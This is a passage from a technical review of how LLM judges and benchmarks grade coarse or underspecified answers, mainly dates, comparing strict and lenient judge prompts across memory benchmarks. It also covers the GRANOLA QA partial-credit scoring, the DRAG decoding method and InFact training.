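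These judges are now more than two years old, and later tests have produced conflicting results. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges recognized valid outputs more than 96% of the time but invalid ones less than 25% of the time. Those judges were strongly lenient, although the figures cover outputs in general rather than dates.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found the opposite with a current model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One of their judges saw only the question, the reference answers and the reply. They told it to return 1 or 0, consider "requested precision" and give 0 to partially correct answers. They ran it on 998 short answers, and human annotators had looked up the facts for 400 of them. The judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected about 20% of the right ones.

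Part of the difference comes from how the humans decided which answers were right. In *Judging the Judges*, the annotators compared each answer with the reference answers, as the judges did. Feng and colleagues' annotators never saw the reference answers, so a judge that kept to an incomplete list looked too strict. One question was where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answers name Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the reply was "Melbourne". The judge gave it 0, but the humans accepted it. A judge told to reject underspecified answers should probably reject this one, so the apparent error is a disagreement about how precise the answer had to be.

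*Beyond Case Law* (2026) has a similar result for questions about Korean fire-safety rules. GPT-4o graded its own answers against official ones, under instructions that required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive". In 10.8% of all cases it rejected an answer that humans accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that humans rejected. Most of the wrong rejections occurred when the official answer was short and GPT-4o's answer gave more detail, although the paper's first examples of them are answers that are true but underspecified. The few answers it wrongly accepted were generic ones that lacked a necessary name, such as that of a ministry.

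Judges that reason before they answer may follow the reference answer more closely. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answers to science questions with wrong ones, the grading accuracy of Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while that of a version that reasons first fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. A judge that follows the reference answer should be better at detecting a missing day, but none of these studies measures how often judges do this. Anyone who relies on a strict rule can easily test it by taking a hundred correct dates, deleting the day from each and counting how many the judge still accepts.

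### MultiTempBench and calculated dates

Marking underspecified answers wrong is easiest to defend when the question contains everything needed for a full answer. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, MultiTempBench. Its 15,000 examples come from 750 English questions that contain complete dates, translated into four other languages, with the dates written in four formats per language. The tasks are date arithmetic, time zone conversion and deciding how an event relates to a date. In one example, the model must work out when a tower was ready, given that builders started it on 27 December 2000 and needed exactly 14 years.

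MultiTempBench uses GPT-4o to assign SimpleQA's three grades, but under its prompt, partial answers count as "incorrect" instead of "not attempted". In date arithmetic, the day, month and year must all match. If the correct date is 27 December 2014, "December 2014" and "27 December 2015" are both incorrect. Dates can be in any format, and where a date such as 03/04/2025 has two valid readings, the reference lists both and the judge accepts either.

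In their main text, Bhatia and colleagues describe incorrect answers more narrowly than the prompt does, as "mutually exclusive" with the accepted ones. "December 2014" is not mutually exclusive with 27 December 2014, so the main text implies a different grade from the one the prompt requires. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 87% of 250 answers in several languages, but there is no separate figure for partial dates.

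A model that replies "December 2014" to the tower question had enough information to give the day, because the day was in the question. It either failed to carry the day through the calculation or left it out of the answer. Recalled facts are different, because a model may know the month of an event without ever having learned the day. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models can combine facts they know, applies the strict rule to recalled facts too. It marks a reply with only the year incorrect if the question requires the month and year. It also counts an abstention as incorrect for any real-world fact from before the model's training cutoff. Under these rules, a model that is unsure of the month scores no worse by guessing than by giving only the year or abstaining.

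### The case for strict marking

A vague answer fails the request. Someone who asks for the day of a hearing so they can book a train can't use "July 2023", and neither can a program that needs a full date for a calendar entry. If a benchmark gives full marks for the month alone, its score doesn't measure whether a model can give the detail people asked for.

Full credit for coarse answers would also reward evasion, as it would in SimpleQA. "This century" is a true answer to most questions about recent events, so a grader needs a cutoff, and the level of detail in the reference answer is a clear one. Such a rule also makes grading more consistent. The annotators who used the "December" rule agreed almost perfectly, although many of the quiz answers they marked were names, which leave less room for dispute.

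The "December" rule compares the answer with the reference and doesn't mention the question. A judge applying it literally could fail a correct year when the question asks only for a year but the reference is a full date. SimpleQA's instructions avoid this by requiring only what the question asks for. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, has a looser rule in one of its prompts, under which the judge should accept "reasonable generalizations" that still answer the question unambiguously and reject answers too vague to establish the reference's core claim. This is closer to how people judge usefulness, but it leaves the judge to decide what is reasonable.

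### What a single label hides

The main objection to strict marking is that it gives vague and false answers the same label. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions about dates and get 60 full dates right. For the other 40, one gives only the correct month and the other gives a false date. Both score 60%, but anyone who plans around the answers would much prefer the assistant that never names the wrong day. Developers also need to know which failure they have. An assistant that drops the day may only need an instruction to copy the whole date from the source page, but that won't help an assistant that invents dates.

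Marking true answers wrong can also distort confidence scores that are adjusted using those grades. Feng and colleagues had two models state their confidence in each answer, then used exact-match labels to choose rules for adjusting it. Exact match had rejected 42% of the correct test answers. When the system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 80%, the chosen rules let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidences and blocked only 7.8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the harm was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the exact-match rejections had little to do with granularity, but a grader that marks a correct month wrong because it lacks the day would also push a system towards withholding true answers.

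Putting vague answers in their own error category addresses most of the objection without giving them any credit. V-GEMS does this by scoring a vague answer 0 and recording the type of error. For the two assistants, the report would list 40 imprecise answers for one and 40 false answers for the other. A reader who needs only the month could then count the 40 imprecise answers as correct and get a score of 100% for the first assistant.

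*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, grades accurate but coarse answers as partially correct. One question asks for the heating value of coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but "not at the correct level of detail", while "28.0" is incorrect. The grade "not attempted" is only for replies that give no answer, so true but coarse answers aren't counted as refusals, though they can be in SimpleQA.

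Two of the judges that Feng and colleagues tested could give scores between 0 and 1, and were told that getting a fact wrong is worse than leaving it out. So if the correct date is 21 July 2023, "21 July 2023" should score highest, then "July 2023", then "19 July 2023".

Graders apply finer categories less consistently. Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice on up to 427 answers. In-between verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the least likely to be repeated on the second run, while "correct" and "incorrect" were much more stable. A count of imprecise answers will therefore be noisier than the strict score reported beside it.

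The count of underspecified answers can also be too low. If the classifier receives only answers that scored 0, it misses the vague ones that the first judge marked correct. At GPT-4 Turbo's detection rate in *Judging the Judges*, the category would include only about ten of 30 underspecified answers, and the other 20 would count as correct.

For dates, a short program can distinguish false replies from underspecified ones without a judge. It splits the reply and the reference answer into year, month and day and compares the parts that the reply contains. If any part differs, the reply is false. If every part matches but the reply lacks one that the question asks for, it is underspecified. "July 2023" then gets the same label on every run. The program needs a clean date, so a person or a language model would still have to grade a reply such as "in the summer of 2023".

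## Graders told to be generous about dates

People chatting about their lives usually say "yesterday" or "next month" rather than giving a date that a short program could split into year, month and day. Researchers who test memory for conversations therefore rely on LLM judges, and many tell the judge to be generous.

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, one of two benchmarks that recur in this work. LoCoMo is a set of long conversations between pairs of invented people. Language models play both speakers, each with a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, and human annotators correct the inconsistencies. The conversations average about 300 turns over up to 35 sessions. The system under test answers questions about what the speakers said and did, and when. Maharana and colleagues scored answers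 by F1 and found that models trailed people by 56% overall and by 73% on temporal questions.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. In the shorter version, the evidence for each question is in a chat history of about 115,000 tokens. The user mentions facts in passing, such as a new car when asking about car insurance. The questions test whether the assistant can find a fact, combine information from several sessions, keep up with facts that change, reason about time, and abstain when the history contains no answer.

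Temporal questions make up a large part of both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. *ContextFact* (2026) counts 321 among 1,540 questions from ten LoCoMo conversations, excluding the adversarial questions, and 133 among 500 in LongMemEval.

To answer a "when" question, a system often has to find a remark and work out the date from the day of the conversation. In one LoCoMo chat, dated 8 May 2023, a speaker says she went to a support group "yesterday", so the answer is 7 May 2023. Sometimes the conversation supports only a coarse answer. If someone says in May 2022 that they went to India last year, the best answer is 2021, and any month would be a guess. The required precision therefore varies by question, and the judge has to account for that.

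### From a shell necklace to a date

The most widely copied LoCoMo judge prompt goes back to *MemGPT* (2023), a paper on a system that moves information between a model's context window and outside storage. Its judge graded answers to questions about earlier chats. The prompt includes a sample question about what someone got on their last trip to Hawaii, with "A shell necklace" as the reference answer. The judge is told to be "generous" and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic".

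The original prompt includes six sample replies to illustrate how generous the grader should be. A list of souvenirs that includes the necklace passes. A list with a surfboard, a mug and some coasters fails, and so does a reply from someone who can't remember. Another passing reply, "That cute necklace", doesn't mention the shells, so the prompt does accept an underspecified answer, but it has no rule for dates.

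In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) adapted the prompt for LoCoMo to test their memory system. They kept the Hawaii question and the call for generosity, dropped the six sample replies and added a passage about time. According to that passage, the reference answer will be a specific date, month or year, and the reply may be longer or use a relative expression such as "last Tuesday" or "next month". The judge should accept the reply if it refers to "the same date or time period as the gold answer", even if the format differs, as with "May 7th" and "7 May".

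The new version leaves out the sample replies, so the judge has less guidance. The mug example showed that an answer of the right kind still fails if it names the wrong thing. Without it, "19 July 2023" arguably touches on the same topic as "21 July 2023", and only the passage about time rules it out.

### Two ways to read "the same date or time period"

Suppose the reference answer is 21 July 2023 and the reply is "July 2023". On a strict reading, the reply is wrong because a month is not the same as a day. The words "time period" then matter only when the reference answer is itself a period, as with the trip to India in 2021. The prompt's examples fit this reading, since "last Tuesday" means a day and "next month" means a month.

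On a loose reading, the reply only has to name a period that contains the correct date. "July 2023" passes, but so does "2023", and the wording even allows "the 2020s". The repeated call for generosity favours this reading. A strict reading is also reasonable, so the grade depends on which one a given judge model applies.

The same doubt arises when the reply is more specific than the reference answer. If the reference answer is "July 2023" because the speaker only said "last month", the reply "21 July 2023" has the right month but includes an invented day. A judge who follows the loose reading could easily accept it.

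Relative expressions cause a separate problem because the template gives the judge the question, the reference answer and the reply, but not the date of the conversation. If the reply says "last Friday", the judge can check that 21 July 2023 was a Friday, but it can't determine which Friday is meant, so it has to either accept the reply without verifying it or reject it.

How much any of this affects a score also depends on how researchers word the prompt. Chhikara and colleagues told the answering model to convert relative expressions into specific dates, months or years and to avoid "vague time references". *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) instead prompts the model for "an approximate date" on LoCoMo's temporal questions. A model that follows this instruction may leave out a day it could have given.

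### Copies and rewordings

Researchers were still copying the passage about time in late 2026, for example in *MGMem* (2026). They usually justify it by citing differences in form. *Cognis* (2026) says its grading is flexible about time formats, and *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) mentions wordiness, paraphrase and alternative date formats. These are good reasons to accept "May 7th" for "7 May", but they are irrelevant to whether "May" alone should pass.

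Papers also use different judge models, which may resolve the ambiguity differently. *Latent Personal Memory* uses GPT-5-mini, *ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini with a near-verbatim copy of the prompt, and *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) uses gpt-oss-120b.

Some rewordings come closer to settling whether a coarser date is correct. In *AMA* (2026), the judge accepts a relative expression that logically refers to the same period, and marks a reply correct if its time reference resolves to "the same value". "July 2023" and "21 July 2023" are different values, so this wording favours rejecting the coarser date, although it doesn't mention missing days.

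*Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) replaces the two labels with a score from 0 to 3. A reply that contradicts the reference answer gets 0, and one that is "vague or generic" and uses no specific information from the conversation gets 1. This separates vague replies from false ones, but "July 2023" is still hard to score because it omits the day yet may well repeat specific information from the conversation.

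### LongMemEval: strict about parts, lenient about counts

Wu and colleagues wrote a separate judge prompt for temporal questions. Under it, the judge accepts a reply that contains the correct answer, an equivalent of it, or all the intermediate steps that lead to it. The judge rejects a reply that contains "only a subset of the information required by the answer". When the correct answer is "21 July 2023", the reply "July 2023" fails because it has only two of the three parts. Like the "December" rule in *Judging the Judges*, this rule doesn't refer to how much detail the question asked for.

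Under the same prompt, the judge should also forgive an error of one when the question asks for a number of days, weeks or months. The prompt's example is a reply of 19 days when the answer is 18. This makes sense for days, as it did for the chief justice's length of service in SimpleQA Verified. It also makes some sense for weeks, because 18 days is two full weeks but rounds to three.

If a grader accepts answers that are off by one, the error it allows depends on the unit in the question. Suppose two events are exactly 14 days apart. If the question asks for days, "15 days" passes and "16 days" fails. If it asks for weeks, "three weeks" passes, although it is a week too long. When the correct answer is one month, "two months" passes, although it is double the true length.

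"Between two and three weeks" is a true but coarse description of an 18-day gap. The judge should reject it because it doesn't contain the correct answer, yet accept "19 days", which is false on the benchmark's own count.

The concession's literal wording covers numbers of days, not calendar dates, so "20 July 2023" should still be marked wrong when the reference answer is 21 July. A judge might still apply it to neighbouring dates. Wu and colleagues compared their GPT-4o judge with human experts on 30 temporal questions, each answered by two models, and the judge was right on 59 of the 60 answers. They give no separate figure for partial or neighbouring dates.

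### Three other rules

In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built EverMemBench from group chats at an invented company, where employees discuss five projects over a simulated year. Their judge accepts a date up to one day before or after the reference answer, on the grounds that time zone processing can shift dates. A message sent at 23:30 UTC on 21 July arrives at 07:30 on 22 July in Beijing, so two accurate systems could record different days for it. The allowance doesn't cover an answer that omits the day. That answer would have to pass the judge's general test of semantic equivalence, and it isn't obvious whether a month can be equivalent to a day.

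*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for a year of conversations between doctors and synthetic patients with chronic diseases. The questions ask for dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD, and the judge is told to be strict. It accepts "January 1, 2024" for "2024-01-01", but the reply must refer to "the same time point". A reply that gives only the month fails, and so does one that gives a neighbouring day. Wang and colleagues argue that medical memory needs unusual precision because a patient's condition can change quickly. In their example, fasting blood glucose rises from 7.2 to 9.8 mmol/L over a couple of days, and an assistant that remembered only the month couldn't put the two readings in order.

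The most tolerant rule for coarse dates is in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026), whose judge accepts a year or decade consistent with the reference answer, but not a century. The judge grades answers to MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia. The paper uses these questions to train models to recognize when they have enough evidence to answer.

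Whether the grader accepts a coarser date affects what the models learn. Li and colleagues have a model answer repeatedly from the same evidence, then use the share of answers the grader accepts as the training target for the model's confidence. Suppose a model answers ten times and gives the correct full date three times, only the correct year five times and a false date twice. The target is 0.8 if the grader accepts the year and 0.3 if it requires the day. The higher target teaches the model that it can answer now, whereas the lower one teaches it to look for more evidence first.

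The table shows how the date rules apply to the question "When did the meeting take place?", with 21 July 2023 as the reference answer. "Undecided" means the rule's wording does not settle the case.

| Rule | 21 July 2023 | July 2023 | 2023 | 20 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo prompt from Chhikara and colleagues: same date or time period | accept | undecided | undecided | reject |
| LongMemEval: no subsets, but counts may be off by one | accept | reject | reject | reject |
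| EverMemBench: one day either way | accept | undecided | undecided | accept |
| MedMemoryBench: same time point | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| MuSiQue judge: consistent year or decade, but not century | accept | accept | accept | reject |

The exact date is the only answer that all five rules grade the same way. The MuSiQue judge accepts the true but coarse answers and rejects the date that is one day off. The EverMemBench judge accepts the date that is one day off, and it will reject the coarse answers if it interprets semantic equivalence strictly. When the question asks for a count, LongMemEval also accepts an answer that is off by one and rejects coarse answers.

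A pass in EverMemBench also means that the true date is the stated day or one of its two neighbours, whereas a pass from the MuSiQue judge may mean only that the true date lies somewhere in the stated decade, a span of about 3,650 days. The coarser answer has the advantage that the asker can see what is missing. Someone told "July 2023" can ask for the day, but someone told "20 July 2023" has no reason to check whether it is a day off.

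### Why researchers chose leniency

Word overlap, the older alternative to a judge, handles dates badly. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of a reference answer, "Alice was born in March", and a reply, "Alice is born in July". Three of the five words match, so the false reply gets an F1 score of 0.60. A correct reply of "May 7th" scores lower, at 0.50 against "7 May", because "7th" and "7" count as different words. A reply of "yesterday" gets zero even if it is right.

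Long replies also score lower under F1. Chen and colleagues graded LoCoMo answers with both F1 and a judge. With one answering model, the memory system A-Mem scored 33.0% by F1 and 43.6% with the judge. GEPA, a method that learns from records of earlier attempts, scored only 10.4% by F1 but 57.0% with the judge, so the choice of grader reversed their order. Differences in length and wording probably explain much of the gap, and a grader that penalizes those differences measures style more than memory.

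But a judge can be flexible about form and still require detail. The MedMemoryBench prompt tells the judge to accept any date format but require the day. The prompt with the "December" rule in *Judging the Judges* likewise allows wordy replies. It also lets the judge answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" when it lacks the knowledge to decide, so a person can review the case.

### What leniency costs

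Scores on the same benchmark are not comparable when they come from different grading prompts. *SimpleMem* (2026) grades LongMemEval with the generous LoCoMo prompt, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. A reply that gives only the month might pass under that prompt but should fail under the one Wu and colleagues wrote for LongMemEval. *HEAMS* (2026) keeps the original LongMemEval rules but places them inside its own judge prompt and uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of GPT-4o.

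Suppose a memory system gives the correct month without the day on 100 of the 321 temporal questions in LoCoMo. If the judge switches from the strict reading of "time period" to the loose one, the system's score rises by 31 points on temporal questions and by 6.5 points overall. Two papers could report scores that far apart for the same answers and the same prompt because they used different judge models.

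The cleanest test would be to grade the same answers under a strict prompt and a generous one, and count the grades that change. An experiment in MedMemoryBench varies the judge model instead. Mem0, a memory system from Chhikara and colleagues, scored 35.0% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 48.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Letta, another memory system, scored highest of the six methods under all four judges. These scores cover all kinds of question, not just dates, but they show that changing the judge can move a score by 13 points even when the instructions are strict.

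A generous judge can also hide a fault that developers would want to fix. If a system stores "July" when the user said "21 July", a judge that accepts the month gives it the same score as a system that kept the day. The problem gets worse when the judge's verdict also serves as a reward, as in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, because the system then gets no extra reward for searching for the day.

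## GRANOLA QA: credit for correct answers at several levels of detail

When the correct answer is a specific day in July 2023, a lenient judge may give "July 2023" full marks, while a strict one marks it wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed partial credit. Their method, GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), compares each reply with a list of correct answers ordered from most to least detailed.

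Many benchmarks store several reference answers to a question and treat them as interchangeable. One example in the paper is the question of where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. If the stored answers are "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", an ordinary grader rejects "London", although the Barbican is in London. Adding "London" to the list would give it the same credit as the building's name. In GRANOLA QA, the two names for the Barbican share level 1, "London" could be level 2, and "UK" could be level 3.

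The grader finds the most detailed level that the reply matches, called i, and gives two scores. Accuracy is 1 for a match at any level and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

or 0 if nothing matches. The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly the value falls from one level to the next. With λ = 0.5, each step down multiplies the score by about 0.61. The table applies this to a meeting held on 21 July 2023, assuming a grader that understands dates.

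| Reply | Level | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| July 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 19 July 2023 | none | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | none | left out of the average | 0 |

These scores distinguish the two assistants that strict marking rated equally, each with 60 correct full dates in 100. The assistant that gave the correct month in the other 40 cases has a GRANOLA accuracy of 100% and an average informativeness of 0.84, while the one that gave false dates has 60% and 0.60. A true month also scores higher than "I don't know", which isn't possible under SimpleQA's three grades.

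### Building the dataset

Yona and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a set that other researchers had made by turning facts in the Wikidata database into questions with fixed templates, such as "Where was [X] born?" They dropped the templates whose answers were already coarse, such as those asking for a continent, and kept only questions with a single stored answer.

They then looked up the Wikidata descriptions of the person or thing in the question and of the answer. Google's language model PaLM 2-L used these descriptions to write an ordered list of answers. For the birthplace of the Russian actor Alexander Ostuzhev, Yona and colleagues show the list "Voronezh", "Voronezh Oblast", "Central Russia" and "Russia".

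About 30% of names matched several Wikidata entries, and the program took the one with the lowest identification number, which was sometimes the wrong entry. For a question about the author of a work called *Hollywood*, it found the description of the Los Angeles neighbourhood. The researchers therefore had a language model check whether each description fitted its question, and they removed 1,409 examples that failed. They also removed examples with missing or duplicated answers and deleted stock replies such as "person" and "university". The cleaning affected 2,378 examples, about 16%. The finished dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions from 16 templates, with an average of 2.9 answers each.

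The researchers checked 124 of the questions and their 358 answers by hand. Every answer was factually correct, but 6% of the questions had a trivial answer and 9% had answers in the wrong order. An answer is trivial if someone could give it without knowing which person or thing the question is about. "Earth" is a trivial answer to any question about a birthplace, and "a music label" is one to a question about which label represents a singer. Wrong order can give a vaguer answer more credit than a detailed one. For the owner of a stadium in Utah, the list has "a public university" before "a public university in Utah", so with λ = 0.5 the first earns 0.61 and the second 0.37.

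### No questions about dates

The paper's experiments give no direct evidence about coarse dates, because none of the 16 question templates is about when something happened. The templates cover where someone was born, died or studied, who wrote or owns something, which company makes a product, and similar facts. Dates appear only in the paper's best-known examples, such as the opening one about Barack Obama's birth, for which both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are correct.

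Dates would be easier to label than places or people, because a short program can turn "21 July 2023" into "July 2023" and "2023" without any database or language model. But the matching rule would need to change. Yona and colleagues count a match when the F1 score, which measures shared words, exceeds a threshold. They list "London" as matching "London Borough of Sutton" with an F1 of 0.40, so the threshold is apparently lower than that. The replies "2023", "July 2023" and even "19 July 2023" all have an F1 of at least 0.50 against "21 July 2023", so all three would match level 1 and get full marks for informativeness.

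Word overlap also produces some false matches for places. "Voronezh Oblast" shares enough words with "Voronezh" to match at level 1, although it names the region, not the city.

### DRAG: keeping what several answers share

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a way to make a model answer less precisely when it is unsure, without any training. Their main example is the birth date of a man named Mark Bils.

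1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output. In December 2023, ChatGPT's replies about Bils included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958".
2. Give all the replies to a language model and ask for the most specific answer that is consistent with every one of them. These three dates share only the year, so the result is "1958".
3. If the replies have nothing meaningful in common, return "I don't know".

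Bils was born on December 1, 1958. All three dates are wrong, but they share the correct year. A majority vote, the more common way to combine several replies, would have picked one of the wrong dates.

DRAG can also discard correct detail. Since the final answer must fit every reply, one stray reply is enough to make it coarser. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model asked where the actress Leslie Ash was born replied "Manchester", "Edmonton" and "London", and DRAG returned "England". The reference answers are Clapham, London and England, so the reply "London" was correct and more informative than DRAG's answer. Adding more replies can make the shared answer coarser but never finer. More randomness has a similar effect because it makes the replies more varied.

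The method also depends on the model's errors varying between replies. If a model has learned a false date from a widely copied web page and repeats it every time, the replies match and DRAG returns the full false date.

### Results with PaLM 2

The experiments used two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, without web search. The figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much the scoring and the answering method each affect the results.

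Under ordinary decoding, where the model gives its single most likely reply, accuracy rose only about 5 points when Yona and colleagues accepted coarser answers. The model seldom gave a coarse answer, even when it was wrong about the details. With DRAG, the gain was close to 20 points. The table shows the medium-sized model's results. In the first two rows, the figures for coarser answers are calculated as the remainder.

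| Method | Correct at level 1 | Correct but coarser | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 43% | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 37% | 6% | 37% | 20% |
| DRAG | 38% | 20% | 35% | 7% |

Letting the model abstain and using DRAG each removed about the same number of wrong answers, and both lost a few of the most detailed correct ones. But DRAG gave a true, coarser answer to many questions that the model would otherwise have declined. This is the best argument for crediting coarse answers. If a model can give the right year but not the right day, a choice between a full date and "I don't know" forces it to either guess the day or withhold the year.

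BLEURT, a trained model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, could not replace the ordered lists. Yona and colleagues used it to compare each reply with the single most detailed answer. Replies that were correct at level 1 averaged 0.83, while true but coarser replies averaged 0.28, almost the same as the 0.26 for wrong ones.

The researchers also sorted the questions by how many page views the subject's Wikipedia article gets. Ordinary accuracy fell steeply for obscure subjects. With DRAG, accuracy at any level fell at first and then levelled off, but ordinary decoding did not show this levelling off. They concluded that the model knew something about even very rare subjects, only in less detail.

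### Where the 10–15% estimate comes from

To show that the problem is common, Yona and colleagues state that differences in granularity account for roughly 10–15% of the disagreements between text matching and human graders. They cite two studies for this figure, but only one measured it.

The upper figure, 15.0%, is Kamalloo and colleagues' share of the correct answers that exact match had rejected. It amounts to about 5% of all the answers they judged, close to the 5-point gain that PaLM 2 got under ordinary decoding.

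The other citation is to *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (Zheng, Huang and Chang, 2023), which sorted ChatGPT's mistakes on 200 questions into types. The paper counted answers as specificity errors if they were too general, such as "author" for "playwright", or too specific. These errors made up 6 of GPT-3.5's 70 mistakes (about 9%) and 3 of GPT-4's 51 (about 6%). When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the evidence it needed, 2 of its 14 mistakes were specificity errors. These are shares of the answers that people judged wrong, whereas the 15.0% is a share of the answers that people judged right, so they cannot be combined into a range.

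An earlier count, in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), supports the estimate better. It covers 50 sampled questions on which people accepted answers that text matching rejected. Differences in granularity, such as "1982" against "October 1982", explained 14% of the cases that people rated definitely correct and 6% of those they rated possibly correct. Both this count and the 15.0% come from Natural Questions, and the share could well be higher on a benchmark with more dates.

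### Knowledge or a good guess

Coarse answers are easier to guess. Someone who knows only that an event took place in the 2010s has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing the year and about 1 in 3,650 of guessing the day. If a grader accepts the year, more of a model's accuracy may come from guessing. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a model that answers "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian.

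Excluding trivial answers does not prevent correct guesses based on a name. An answer counts as trivial if someone could give it with the name blanked out. This excludes "Earth" but not "Russia", because the clue to "Russia" is in the name itself.

The objection is most serious for the result on rare subjects. A model trained on no text about an obscure writer can still guess the writer's country from the name in the question, about as well as it could for a famous writer. Accuracy would then level off for rare subjects even if the model had no information about them. A useful control would be a program that predicts the country from the spelling of the name alone. If DRAG's answers were no more accurate than that program's, the levelling off would show only that names are informative. The paper doesn't report such a comparison, so its claim that models hold coarse knowledge of rare subjects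 is plausible but unproven.

Lucky guesses inflate the score if it is meant to measure what a model has learned. A guess that is usually right may still be good enough for someone sorting a list of writers by country, as long as they know it is a guess, but the scores don't record whether an answer was marked as one.

### What λ decides

The two GRANOLA scores involve a judgement about how much detail should count, expressed as λ. When λ is 0, every correct level earns full marks and informativeness equals accuracy. As λ grows very large, only level 1 earns anything, as in strict marking. Values in between are compromises, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

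The choice of λ can change whether ordinary decoding or DRAG scores higher. The next table applies three values of λ to the medium-sized PaLM 2 results, counting all the coarser answers under ordinary decoding as level 2. For DRAG, 12% of the answers matched level 2, and the 8% that matched still coarser levels count here as level 3.

| λ | Value of level 2 | Ordinary decoding | DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
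| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

DRAG is clearly better when coarse answers keep most of their value, but ordinary decoding overtakes it at a λ of about 0.6. Yona and colleagues report that DRAG improved both accuracy and informativeness, though only the informativeness finding depends on λ.

λ also sets how sure a model should be before it adds detail. Suppose a model is certain that a meeting took place in July 2023 and thinks the 21st has a probability p of being the day. If it names the day, its expected informativeness is p, because a wrong day matches nothing. If it gives only the month, it earns exp(−λ). It should therefore name the day when p is above 0.90 for λ = 0.1, above 0.61 for λ = 0.5 and above 0.37 for λ = 1.

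Informativeness falls by the same proportion at each coarser level, so no value of λ fits someone who needs a specific level of detail. For someone who needs only the month, "21 July 2023" and "July 2023" are equally useful and "2023" is useless.

The steps between levels also vary in size, because the score depends on an answer's position in the list and not on how much the answer rules out. A country is level 3 in a list that runs from town to county to country, but "Russia" is level 4 in the list for Ostuzhev, which also includes "Central Russia". With λ = 0.5, the correct country gets 0.37 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. Adding "summer 2023" between the month and the year would also lower the score for "2023". When the question is who August von Hayek's child is, "an economist" is level 2 and gets 0.61, although it fits a great many people. For dates, a score based on the width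 of the interval would avoid this problem.

### InFact: training on the ordered answers

An ordered list of answers can also be used to train a model. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) trained small open models on 3,000 questions, 1,000 of them from GRANOLA QA. The other 2,000 questions have lists as answers, such as all the awards a person has won, and a reply counts as more informative if it names more of the correct items.

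Training had two stages. In the first, the model answered each question. If the answer was correct but not at the most detailed level, the researchers trained the model on an answer one level finer. If the answer was wrong, they trained the model to say that it didn't know. In the second stage, they gave a reward of 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

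The reward falls more slowly than the exponential score as answers get coarser. Levels 1 to 4 earn 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50, compared with 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22 for λ = 0.5. But a wrong answer now loses points, so the model should be more careful about adding detail. If it is sure of the month, it should name the day only when its confidence in the day is above about 85%. It should give a full date instead of abstaining only when its confidence is above 50%, whereas under the exponential score any guess is at least as good as abstaining.

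On GRANOLA QA questions, accuracy rose by 11 to 14 points across five models, and informativeness rose by 9 to 14. Llama-3.1-8B went from 61.1% to 74.8% in accuracy and from 53.4% to 64.2% in informativeness. Dividing informativeness by accuracy gives the average value of a correct answer, which changed little, from 0.87 to 0.86. This model seems to have given more correct answers without making them more detailed. The calculation is invalid if the accuracy figure excludes abstentions, as it does in the original definition.

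On TriviaQA, the same model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. It had learned to abstain on about a third of the questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

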